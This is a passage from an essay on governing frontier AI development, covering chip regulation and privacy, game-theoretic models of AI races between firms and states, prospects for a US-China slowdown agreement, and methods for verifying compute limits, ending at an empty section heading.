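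How dangerous the equipment is depends on what it records. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander defends the chip rules by comparing them with American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections, yet a month's supply costs $14. He guesses that the rules would take chips from about average to one of the most tightly regulated American industries. Nobody would need a licence for a laptop, because training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. He adds that in January 2026 the Trump administration quietly required chipmakers to check their customers' identities and chip security, and that Plan A's critics did not protest.

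That is a good answer to people who object to counting chips, but reading what customers write to AI models raises a separate concern. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan would make nearly all of this text physically accessible to governments. At most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide would carry a full guarantee that operators keep no records. Up to another 100 million would carry a partial guarantee, and up to 100 billion could run with none. If all three limits were reached, the full guarantee would cover one millionth of the world's capacity. Most of the chips would be doing industrial work, so this is not the share of conversations that would be protected, but businesses and political campaigns would also depend on models whose records the state might reach. The AI Futures Project replied that surveillance would be worse under every rival plan except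 a complete halt, and that Plan A would still work with a much larger private share. The first point only compares the plan with its rivals, but the second concedes a change that would reduce the danger.

A government could also easily drop a promise of privacy. Alexander worries that a less idealistic government would adopt the parts of Plan A that concentrate power, such as the ban on new open-weight models, but not the duty to publish research. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers Plan A fairly robust to partial implementation. That may be true of its effect on the pace of AI, but its effect on freedom depends on which parts a government adopts. *Additional research for Plan A* says the team is "especially uncertain" about American domestic governance, which lies further outside its expertise.

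One protection would be to collect less data. To check whether a data centre is training a model, an inspector can look at how heavily the chips communicate with one another, without reading customers' messages. Governments could require monitoring devices that cannot record text, and let foreign inspectors check the devices. Governments would then be less able to catch someone using a permitted model to design a weapon, so the companies would have to do more to detect such misuse.

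### Evidence that nobody acts on

Monitoring can also fail because the people in charge don't act on what it finds. Alexander cites a February 2026 case in which a gunman killed eight people in Canada. OpenAI had banned the killer's account months earlier over violent posts, and about a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police. Its leaders decided against it because they judged that the posts did not meet the threshold of a credible or imminent plan.

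Friedman applies the same reasoning to states. Plan A would have outside evaluators study AI models so that government agencies need less expertise. He accepts that this solves part of the knowledge problem, but it does not give an agency legal authority or the power to enforce its decisions. It also leaves a principal-agent problem, in which people who act for others have interests of their own. An official who approved a model last year may not want to announce that it is dangerous, and a president may not want to halt an industry before an election.

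In Plan A's own story, governments disagree about what to do even though full transparency gives everyone the same facts. In 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after release. Experts all over the world can read the research, but Chinese regulators consider the method safe, while American regulators want a ban. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that covers both countries.

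Legislators can make inaction harder by setting the default in advance. A law could require a training run to stop automatically after a certain test result unless a named official publicly overruled the stop. The official could then no longer avoid responsibility by waiting. But legislators would have to choose the test before they knew how future models would fail, which is the first half of Collingridge's dilemma.

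### Many centres of decision

Krier prefers "polycentric, competitive, or distributed institutions" to controls imposed from above. In polycentric governance, many partly independent decision-makers have overlapping authority. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent much of her career studying it. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared similar neighbourhoods in and around Indianapolis and found that small police departments, whose officers knew the area, served residents at least as well as the large city force did. But several departments could share a crime laboratory at lower cost. Her work suggests giving each task to the level that suits it, since neither small nor large bodies are always best.

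The AI Futures Project claims that Plan A is already "the polycentric, competitive version of AI governance". That is partly true. The agreement would create no global central planner, and the United States and China would each keep their own regulators. Dozens of companies could try different approaches to alignment. But they would all work under one ceiling, which the United States and China would set together, so no country could try a different one.

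Planning at several levels answers Hayek's objection to the extent that it leaves decisions with people who have the relevant knowledge. A hospital can decide how its doctors use AI, and a state can try a liability law that others copy or avoid. Adding more layers of officials would not help, because they would still lack that knowledge. Delegating planning to organised industries would not help either. Hayek called this a halfway house between central planning and competition, and said that it amounts to monopoly. A pacing agreement among the leading AI companies would carry that risk unless outsiders could check it and new companies could join.

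In her work on climate policy, Ostrom acknowledged that when authority is divided, activity can move to places with weaker rules, authorities may contradict one another, and some will leave the effort to others. With AI, a company might have to comply with several laws that define a dangerous model differently, while a less careful rival moves to a place where none of them apply.

Whether overlap makes people safer depends on who can stop a dangerous project. Suppose five authorities examine the same model, and each has a 10% chance of missing a serious danger. If any one of them can block it, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss the danger is

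0.1^5 = 1 in 100,000.

If instead each authority controls only its own territory, and a dangerous model built in any of them threatens everyone, the chance that at least one lets such a model through is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%.

Real authorities would often rely on the same tests and make the same mistakes, so an estimate that assumes they err independently is too hopeful. Overlapping vetoes also block more safe models. If five authorities each wrongly block a safe model 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will block 41% of safe models between them.

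For most uses of AI, the harm stays local, so it is useful for different places to have different rules because people can compare the results. But if one reckless frontier training project could endanger everyone, people everywhere would be only as safe as the weakest rules allowed, so governments would need a common minimum standard for frontier training. That standard would have to be narrow enough for experts to judge, and several bodies would need the power to challenge whoever enforced it.

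## When competition forces everyone to race

A common minimum standard for frontier training would hold back only the companies and countries that accepted it, and their rivals could keep racing. Whether racing is each side's best choice no matter what the other does depends on beliefs about the danger, though people who think planning is hopeless usually assume that it is. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can show which beliefs make racing the best choice.

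### A race between two countries

Suppose two countries each decide whether to slow down or race towards more powerful AI. If both slow down, each gains 5. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other gains nothing, unless there is a catastrophe, which has a 15% chance. If both race, each can expect to gain 5 unless there is a catastrophe, which now has a 20% chance. In a catastrophe, neither side gains anything and each side loses L. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

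A country whose rival slows down gets 5 by slowing too. If it races instead, it can expect

0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × L = 8.5 − 0.15L.

Slowing is therefore better if L is more than 3.5 ÷ 0.15, or about 23.

If the rival races, a country that slows gains nothing and still faces the 15% risk, so it can expect −0.15L. By racing it can expect

0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × L = 4 − 0.2L.

Slowing is now better only if 0.05L is more than 4, that is, if L is above 80. The table shows what one country can expect at three values of L.

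| Loss in a catastrophe (L) | Both slow | It races alone | Both race | It slows while the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 7 | 2 | −1.5 |
| 50 | 5 | 1 | −6 | −7.5 |
| 100 | 5 | −6.5 | −16 | −15 |

With a loss of 10, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is better for each whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2 each, although they could have had 5 each.

With a loss of 50, a country does best to slow if its rival slows and to race if its rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. With a loss of 100, a country does better to slow even if its rival races.

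The second threshold is much higher than the first because slowing down achieves little once the rival is racing. A country that slows down in that situation cuts the risk only from 20% to 15%, and it gives up its share of the gains.

In a stag hunt, each side's choice depends on how much it trusts the other. With a loss of 50, a country should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 27% likely to do the same, but with a loss of 30, that likelihood must be above 71%. Verification can help by making each side more confident that the other will slow down, even if it doesn't change the payoffs.

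Beliefs about the probability of a catastrophe matter too. Someone who thinks racing alone carries a 5% risk rather than 15% would race against a slowing rival unless the loss were above 90.

Some company leaders talk as if they were in a stag hunt. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei said he would prefer that, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would want to keep going even if the others stopped. But nobody is offering them such a deal, so their statements are weak evidence of what either man would do.

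### Why rivals take fewer precautions

Developers also choose how careful to be while they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice as a contest between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then picks a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

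A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. If e is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Another parameter, μ, measures how much skill matters. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race, and when it is small, a team can win by skimping on precautions.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Armstrong and his colleagues thought this was close to the position in 2013, when groups knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to a rival. But with n teams it already had a 1 in n chance of winning, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous for nothing, which costs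 it ε ÷ n. The teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost:

s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n).

If this comes to more than 1, they choose complete safety.

More rivals make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI unsafe. Hostility between teams also adds to the danger because a rival's success hurts more.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but it has to choose a safety level that keeps the runner-up from overtaking it. Let Δ be the difference in capability between the two. To overtake the leader, the runner-up would have to set its safety level at least Δ below the leader's. It has no reason to do so if the leader's safety level is Δ ÷ e or lower, so the leader chooses Δ ÷ e. A leader with a close rival therefore takes hardly any precautions.

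The table applies their formulas with μ set to 1, which gives the following chances of disaster.

| Teams and hostility | Nobody's capability is known | Everyone's capability is known |
|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

Extra teams make the race safer, however, if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters enough. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. When hostility is low and skill matters little, the race can also be safer if teams know everyone's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

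The model has two important limits. It assumes that a disaster is never worse for a team than losing to a rival it hates, so it leaves out much of what people fear about superintelligence. Each team also chooses its precautions only once, so no team can slow down in response to a rival slowing down.

### When rivals can watch and respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the risk of disaster begins when the more capable firm gets ahead of that research. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both stable, so the result depends on what the firms expect of each other. At high risk, only pacing is stable. These ranges resemble the three cases in the game between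 two countries, although here the firms can react to each other at any time. Faster safety research and more patient firms both make pacing easier.

The model also explains why companies might not want a joint slowdown even if they could have one. Suppose that profits grow at a rate k when both firms race, and that safety research moves at a fraction g of the top speed of development. The firms do better by pacing together than by racing together only if racing carries a yearly risk of disaster of at least

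(1 − g) × k.

If k is 10% a year and safety research moves at half the top speed, this comes to about 5% a year. At a yearly risk of 3%, both firms would rather race. In the model, a firm loses only its own profits in a disaster, so it ignores everyone else's losses. An agreement among companies would not solve that problem, but a law or liability for damage could.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. A firm that can hide its internal models' capabilities until release can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it gains more by speeding up while the other holds back. Armstrong and his colleagues seem to have found the opposite, that knowledge of rivals is dangerous. The results differ because a team that chooses once can't respond to what its rivals do later, so learning that a competitor is close only gives it a reason to take more risk. If firms can keep adjusting, each can slow down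 because it sees the other doing so. Frontier AI development is more like this second case because it takes place over many generations of models, but the comparison would no longer hold if one jump in capability could decide the outcome.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped. If the news travels too slowly, both firms may keep going until disaster strikes. Faster news does not always help, because a firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped may wait for that confirmation instead of stopping first, and its rival may do the same. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop under any circumstances, every stable outcome ends in disaster, even when both are willing to stop.

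### When self-interest favours a moratorium

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to states. They argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a country's own interest, even setting aside the good of humanity. Two of them, Anthony Aguirre and Risto Uuk, hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

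In their model, a leading country and a follower each choose to pause or to race. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. Pausing removes that risk but makes a country less likely to win. Each country values its own safe victory at 1 and its rival's at 1 − W, where W is how much more the winner gains than the loser. If the winner loses control, both countries lose C, which can be greater than 1, so the loss from a catastrophe can be larger than the gain from winning. Armstrong and his colleagues did not allow for this.

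The table uses their formulas to show how large C must be before one of two evenly matched countries prefers to pause.

| Situation | If the rival pauses | Even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The winner's advantage is 30% smaller | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| The winner takes everything, but countries are less sure how the race will turn out | 0.8 | 2.2 |

So a moratorium is more likely to suit both countries when they fear losing control more, when defeat would harm them less, and when they are less certain about the technology. In each row, the countries race below the lower value, are in a stag hunt between the two values, and above the higher value each pauses whatever the other does.

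An uneven race can end with the leader pausing and the follower racing. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and that C is 2. In the winner-takes-everything case, the leader prefers to pause even if the follower races, because it has a good chance of winning anyway and more to lose from a catastrophe. The follower still prefers to race, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. It would prefer to pause alongside the leader only if C were at least about 3.6. Roussel and his colleagues call this outcome subversion, and American officials fear it from China.

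The 15% risk is only loosely grounded in evidence. Roussel and his colleagues chose it after looking at surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely. Their model also assumes that if both countries pause, one of them still wins safely, with no loss from the delay and no remaining risk. A real moratorium would delay the benefits and leave some danger, so its supporters would have to show a larger C than these figures suggest.

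Roussel and his colleagues believe leaders increasingly fear losing control. As evidence they cite open letters, polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the first AI safety summit in 2023, and the government safety institutes that followed. But a declaration is easy for a government to sign, and in September 2026 President Trump still rejected a slowdown. Roussel and his colleagues acknowledge that competition dominates for now.

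### Would winning be worth it?

People who want the United States to race for superintelligence often say that the first country to have it could overwhelm any other. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts this premise for the sake of argument, along with the premise that governments understand the stakes and put their own survival first. It concludes that a race would then defeat its own purpose in one of three ways.

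The first danger is war. If superintelligence could disable an enemy's nuclear weapons, China would see an American project to build it as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this only if China failed to notice the project or expected to win the race itself. But a project of that size is hard to hide, and China would expect to win only if it were so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety. The United States would also gain no lead if China could steal the research, but preventing the theft would give China more reason to attack.

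A country that avoided war could still lose control of the AI it built. An overwhelming advantage requires a sudden jump in capability, since rivals could match gradual progress. A sudden jump would leave researchers very little time to develop new methods of control. Losing control would also be most dangerous with a machine able to defeat the world's armies.

Finally, the few people who controlled such a machine could overpower their own country as easily as a foreign one. Katzke and Futerman think this undermines a common reason for racing, which is to protect liberal democracy from China.

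Some researchers conclude that superpowers face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each would hold back if it were confident enough that the other would too. The better mutual restraint is for each superpower compared with a race, the less confident it needs to be that the other will hold back.

They also give an example in which racing makes sense. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the US government considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control, racing is half as dangerous as holding back. Their argument therefore depends on the combined risk of war, loss of control and tyranny being higher than in this example, and they do not estimate any of these probabilities. The argument is also weaker against someone who wants a modest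 economic or military lead, because that person does not claim that the winner would be all-powerful.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that people overestimate the benefits of winning, and that when one country races, its rival becomes more likely to race too. If the United States speeds up because it assumes China is certain to race, it may cause China to do so.

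### The case for pessimism

The software researcher Ali Dasdan thinks the prisoner's dilemma fits AI development well. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, sets out five conditions for what he calls a structural tragedy:

- Many independent actors are involved.
- Each has a choice between two actions, one of which harms the others.
- The harmful action pays better whatever the others do.
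- Everyone would be better off if all of them refrained.
- Enforcing restraint is difficult.

Dasdan compares competition in AI to the history of working hours. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes expected machines to make people so productive that they would work only 15 hours a week within a century. American output per hour rose about sixfold between 1930 and 2007, but annual hours fell by only about a fifth between 1929 and 2000. Dasdan argues that a firm that used its higher productivity to shorten the working week would lose sales to one that used it to produce more. He expects AI companies that slow down to fall behind their competitors in a similar way.

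Dasdan grades each condition by intensity and combines the grades in a "Tragedy Index". On this index, the governance of transformative AI breakthroughs scores worse than climate change, nuclear weapons or bank runs. He also compares AI with past arms control on eight dimensions and finds AI less favourable on most of them. As an example of competitive pressure, he cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides rapidly increased their use of drones while diplomats discussed limits on such weapons.

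Dasdan has computer-checked proofs of his theorems, so the mathematics is sound. Whether AI meets the theorems' conditions is a matter of judgement, and he says his conclusion holds only if the payoffs are as he describes. The disputed condition is that racing leaves a competitor better off whatever the others do. In the two-country game, this holds when L is 10 and fails when L is 50. A firm that lengthens its working week risks tired staff, but a firm that builds an uncontrollable AI could destroy itself along with its competitors.

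Even a prisoner's dilemma need not end in a race if the players meet repeatedly. Take the two countries when L is 10, and suppose they choose afresh each year and will race forever after one betrayal. A country that keeps to the slowdown gets 5 a year. One that breaks it gets 7 once and then 2 a year. Keeping to it is better if the country values next year's result at more than 40% of this year's, since

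(7 − 5) ÷ (7 − 2) = 0.4.

The threat of future racing can deter a country from breaking an agreement only if others would still be able to retaliate. If breaking it once could give that country a permanent lead, or cause a catastrophe that ended the competition, the threat would deter nobody.

### How long a leader can slow down alone

A leader can also use its lead to be more cautious. Suppose it is six months ahead and both sides would advance equally fast at full speed. If the leader stops completely, its rival catches up in six months. If it continues at half speed, it stays ahead for a year but makes only six months of progress in that time. Either way, it has delayed its own development by six months. In general, a leader that slows down alone can delay its development by at most the length of its lead before its rival catches up.

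Measurements of the lead vary with what people compare. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a closed model had first reached the score of the best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap had been 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grew only because no better open-weight model was released in the following month.

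Other estimates are somewhat longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months in September, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. In January, Hassabis said Chinese companies were about six months behind American ones, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*.

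A company that slows down alone falls behind once it has used up its lead over its closest rival, which is often another American company. A national law would slow all American companies together, so they could use the country's lead over China, which is usually longer. The gap between open-weight and closed models is only a rough guide to that lead because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

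None of these leads would provide the extra year or two that Amodei would like for safety work, let alone the many years that Eli Lifland considers necessary. Avi Parrack of Forethought thinks the United States could slow down more than these leads suggest. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. If the two were equally capable, that might let the American company do research about 1.9 times as fast. It could then work at a little over half its full speed and still keep pace.

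If Parrack is right, the delay could last much longer than the present lead, provided the United States keeps its advantage in chips and prevents theft. But that advantage would shrink if China combined the computing power of its companies while American companies kept working separately.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat a country as one person with one set of aims. Roussel and his colleagues admit that real decisions come out of many smaller contests, such as the one between American parties for the presidency every four years. A president might lose votes by slowing the economy before an election. If this reduced the value of a joint slowdown to the president from 5 to 3 in the two-country game, the loss needed to make slowing worthwhile when the rival also slows would rise from about 23 to about 37. Domestic politics could also favor slowing, if voters blamed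 a president for an accident or for lost jobs.

The number of competitors also matters. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. When any of many groups can act alone, the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Few of those programmes could afford frontier training, so there are far fewer serious competitors, but each additional one weakens the reason for restraint. If one more racer added just one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe, a country that could gain 2 units of benefit by joining would do so unless it stood to lose more than 200 in a catastrophe.

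People may also race for reasons other than the gains and losses they expect. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and more immediate reward, but it added to a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The players' willingness to take risks did not fully explain their choices, which were also influenced by how they had started, what their opponent did and the fear of falling behind. However, each player's unsafe choices put only that player at risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm the other side too. Players who knew they could harm both sides might have behaved differently.

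Disagreement about the danger may be the hardest thing to model. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest score. The experts estimated a 16.6% chance (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) that competition would cause a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no new precautions.

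The experts' estimate for competitive dynamics fell to between 5% and 10% with practical precautions, while five other risks, including dangerous capabilities, stayed above 10%. The experts therefore seem to consider competition a serious risk, but one that is easier to reduce than some others. But the lower estimate assumes the precautions are in place, and competition is one reason they might not be.

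The 16.6% is close to the 15% in the two-country game, but they measure different things. Saeri and colleagues counted anything that killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion as a catastrophe. A country could survive many such events, and a government might accept a 16.6% chance of losing $100 billion for the sake of a large economic lead. It would prefer to slow down only if it feared something far worse.

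Two governments can also read the same evidence and disagree. Suppose one believes that L is 10 and the other believes it is 50. The less worried government races whatever the other does. The more worried one would have slowed down with a willing partner, but its best response to a rival that races is to race too. Raising the more worried government's estimate changes nothing until it passes 80. Above that, it slows down alone and leaves the lead to the less worried government. A joint slowdown would become possible if the less worried government raised its estimate above 23.

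## Whether rival states would sign, check and keep an agreement

Two governments that both preferred a joint slowdown would still have to agree on terms, check each other's compliance and keep the agreement going for years. If they failed at any of these, they would go back to racing.

### What China would gain by signing

The AI Futures Project expects China to sign because China is behind. Chinese leaders have the same reasons as American ones to fear losing control of AI, and as Astral Codex Ten notes, they are also losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit them. China would gain substantially. Tom Davidson of Forethought reports that in Plan A, China's share of the world's AI compute rises from 8% before the agreement to 20% by 2040, while the American share falls from about 80% to 35%.

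*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether China sees itself as losing. Chinese industry leads in batteries, industrial robots, rare earths and electricity generation, and the critique estimates the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months. By late 2026 the best downloadable Chinese model was only about three months behind the best public American ones. A confident, rising China might not accept such an invasive agreement to avoid a defeat it does not expect. The AI Futures Project replied that whichever side is falling behind has more reason to want a deal, so if China caught up, the United States would want one more. That is true, but two evenly matched countries might also both expect to win.

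Friedman thinks China might refuse an agreement even if its leaders fully understood the danger. The Communist Party regards technological self-reliance as essential to its own security, to economic growth and to military strength. It might therefore prefer a weaker AI industry under its own control to a stronger one that exposed sensitive research and limited what the Party could do.

How much this preference matters depends on what Chinese leaders expect to happen without an agreement. If they expect AI to advance gradually, they can tolerate staying a few months behind to remain independent. If they expect the United States to build something that could disable their armed forces, refusing inspection would not keep them independent for long. The prospect of a tie will therefore persuade China only if its leaders already take superintelligence seriously. *US and China agree a super intelligence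 dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi Jinping and President Trump agreed in September 2026 to a dialogue on the subject and a channel for reporting incidents, but talking is a much smaller concession than opening data centres to inspectors.

The terms that would attract China are also the ones most likely to put off the United States, because they would give China American research and time to catch up. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to China like containment. Davidson supports the basic logic of Plan A but also worries that if the agreement broke down and nobody destroyed the new chips, China would begin the next race in a much stronger position than it has today. He thinks a decisive Chinese victory would probably put a single dictator in charge of the world.

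Friedman adds that each government would need abilities it lacks. An American president cannot simply command private laboratories, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. The Chinese state directs industry well but is poorly suited to independent audits and truthful disclosure of military work. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies supply chips and the machines that make them, would also want something in return for cooperating.

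A government would want to know how it and a rival would settle disagreements before letting that rival cripple its data centres. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has detailed arrangements for destroying compute but no procedure for deciding what to forbid, apart from bargaining between presidents. The AI Futures Project answered that it would welcome a better design and that bargaining with full transparency would still improve on the present. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires both countries' consent for many decisions. That rule is simple, but it lets either government block harmless work to extract concessions on something else.

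### Trade as leverage

A government can win over a reluctant rival by improving the terms or by raising the penalty for refusing. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should seek a mutual one and be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get it.

In the two-country game, when a catastrophe would lower each country's payoff by 10, a country gets 7 by racing while its rival slows down and 5 by slowing down too. A trade penalty that lowered the payoff from racing by more than 2 would make slowing down the better choice, provided the country trusted its rival to do the same. The penalty therefore helps only if the United States also makes a credible promise to slow down.

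The United States has already used some of this leverage by restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It could still offer to relax those controls as a reward, as Friedman also suggests. But China can retaliate. When it restricted rare earth exports in 2025 during a tariff dispute, the two countries soon agreed to a truce. Open threats might also strengthen Chinese suspicion that pacing is a form of containment. A government that signs only under pressure has more reason to cheat afterwards, so successful threats would make inspection more important.

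### Why inspectors would count chips

An agreement could try to limit data, algorithms or compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, while large amounts of compute fill buildings and draw a lot of power. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by its scientific advisers, calls compute one of the most promising areas for verification, partly because frontier AI requires it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that governments can deny chips to particular buyers and measure how much computing the chips do.

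*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that the chip industry depends on a few companies. ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the most advanced chipmaking machines, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need. A secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible today because it would be too large and complicated. If inspectors could not track a factory's output, the parties to an agreement could shut the factory down.

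Inspectors would have to track new chips to their destinations, supervise the chips they know about and find any hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the first two tasks technically manageable, because governments could halt production or cut a data centre's power if gentler methods failed. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Their analysis leaves out law, commerce and sovereignty, which may cause problems before the technology does.

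### Layers of verification

A chip registry would give every advanced chip an identity and record where it went, from the factory to its destruction. Inspectors could confirm a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the sender. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers to do this would cost less than $1 million over several years.

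Governments could practise using verification methods on export controls before relying on them in a treaty, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes. Its suggestions include video inspections of data centres, which are relatively established, and a newer method in which officials demand the return of randomly chosen chips at short notice. Restricted chips do get past present controls. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, enough for only about 430 chips at $31,000 each, but investigators will not have found every shipment.

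Once inspectors have found a data centre, they have to tell permitted work from forbidden training. They can already enter buildings and read power meters, but a climate simulation can use as much power as a training run. Software that examines power use, network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. However, the operators were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested the software against people trying to fool it.

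Network monitoring can help distinguish training from serving customers because chips that train a model together constantly exchange large updates, while chips that answer questions mostly send text. If inspectors limited each rack of chips to 10 megabytes a second, sending a full update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours, and training takes many thousands of updates. But developers are learning to compress these exchanges and make them less often. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents, over ordinary internet connections.

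Inspectors could also record a data centre's traffic and repeat a random sample of its work on other chips. If they repeated one job in every 100,000, and a cheat had to falsify a million jobs, the chance of escaping would be

(1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 in 22,000.

This assumes that inspectors see all the traffic and that rerunning a job always exposes a false record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would capture the traffic in a way both sides could trust, but offers only a schematic design. Such a device also cannot reveal undeclared data centres.

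The table gives the state of the main methods, largely following Ansari's ratings.

| Method | What it can show | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customs and trade records | Where chips probably went | Usable now |
| Visits by inspectors | What equipment a site contains | Usable now |
| Power metering | That a site is running a large load | Usable now, but cannot identify the work |
| Workload-recognition software | Whether chips are training a model | Usable with honest operators |
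| Chip registry and location checks | Where each chip is | Needs engineering but no new science |
| Network recording with repeated work | Whether declared work is genuine | Designs and early prototypes |
| Meters inside chips | How much computing each chip has done | Needs research |
| Cryptographic proof of training | How a company made a model | Needs research |

Meters inside chips would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work began now, they would be widespread between about 2032 and 2034, so an agreement signed in 2029 would have to start with other methods. Perrigo (2026) describes the engineers working on the technology as a small group in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*. According to Friedman, Plan A's own assessment is that core parts of the work have not started or are not on track.

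*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around these until engineers make substantial progress. The other three rely on people and could make up for some of this weakness: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. Governments could use them with relatively little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are.

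Even with a complete system, each government would have to trust the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the other side not to use inspections for spying. Ansari argues that the equipment need not withstand every attack by a hostile state if it reliably reveals tampering. Nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard. A broken seal would not prove what happened inside, but it would justify demanding an immediate visit.

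An agreement may be unable to cover some activities. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, so an agreement about data centres would probably exclude those devices. Research is also hard to police. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for doing so, some of them designed to find covert projects.

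### What a covert project could do

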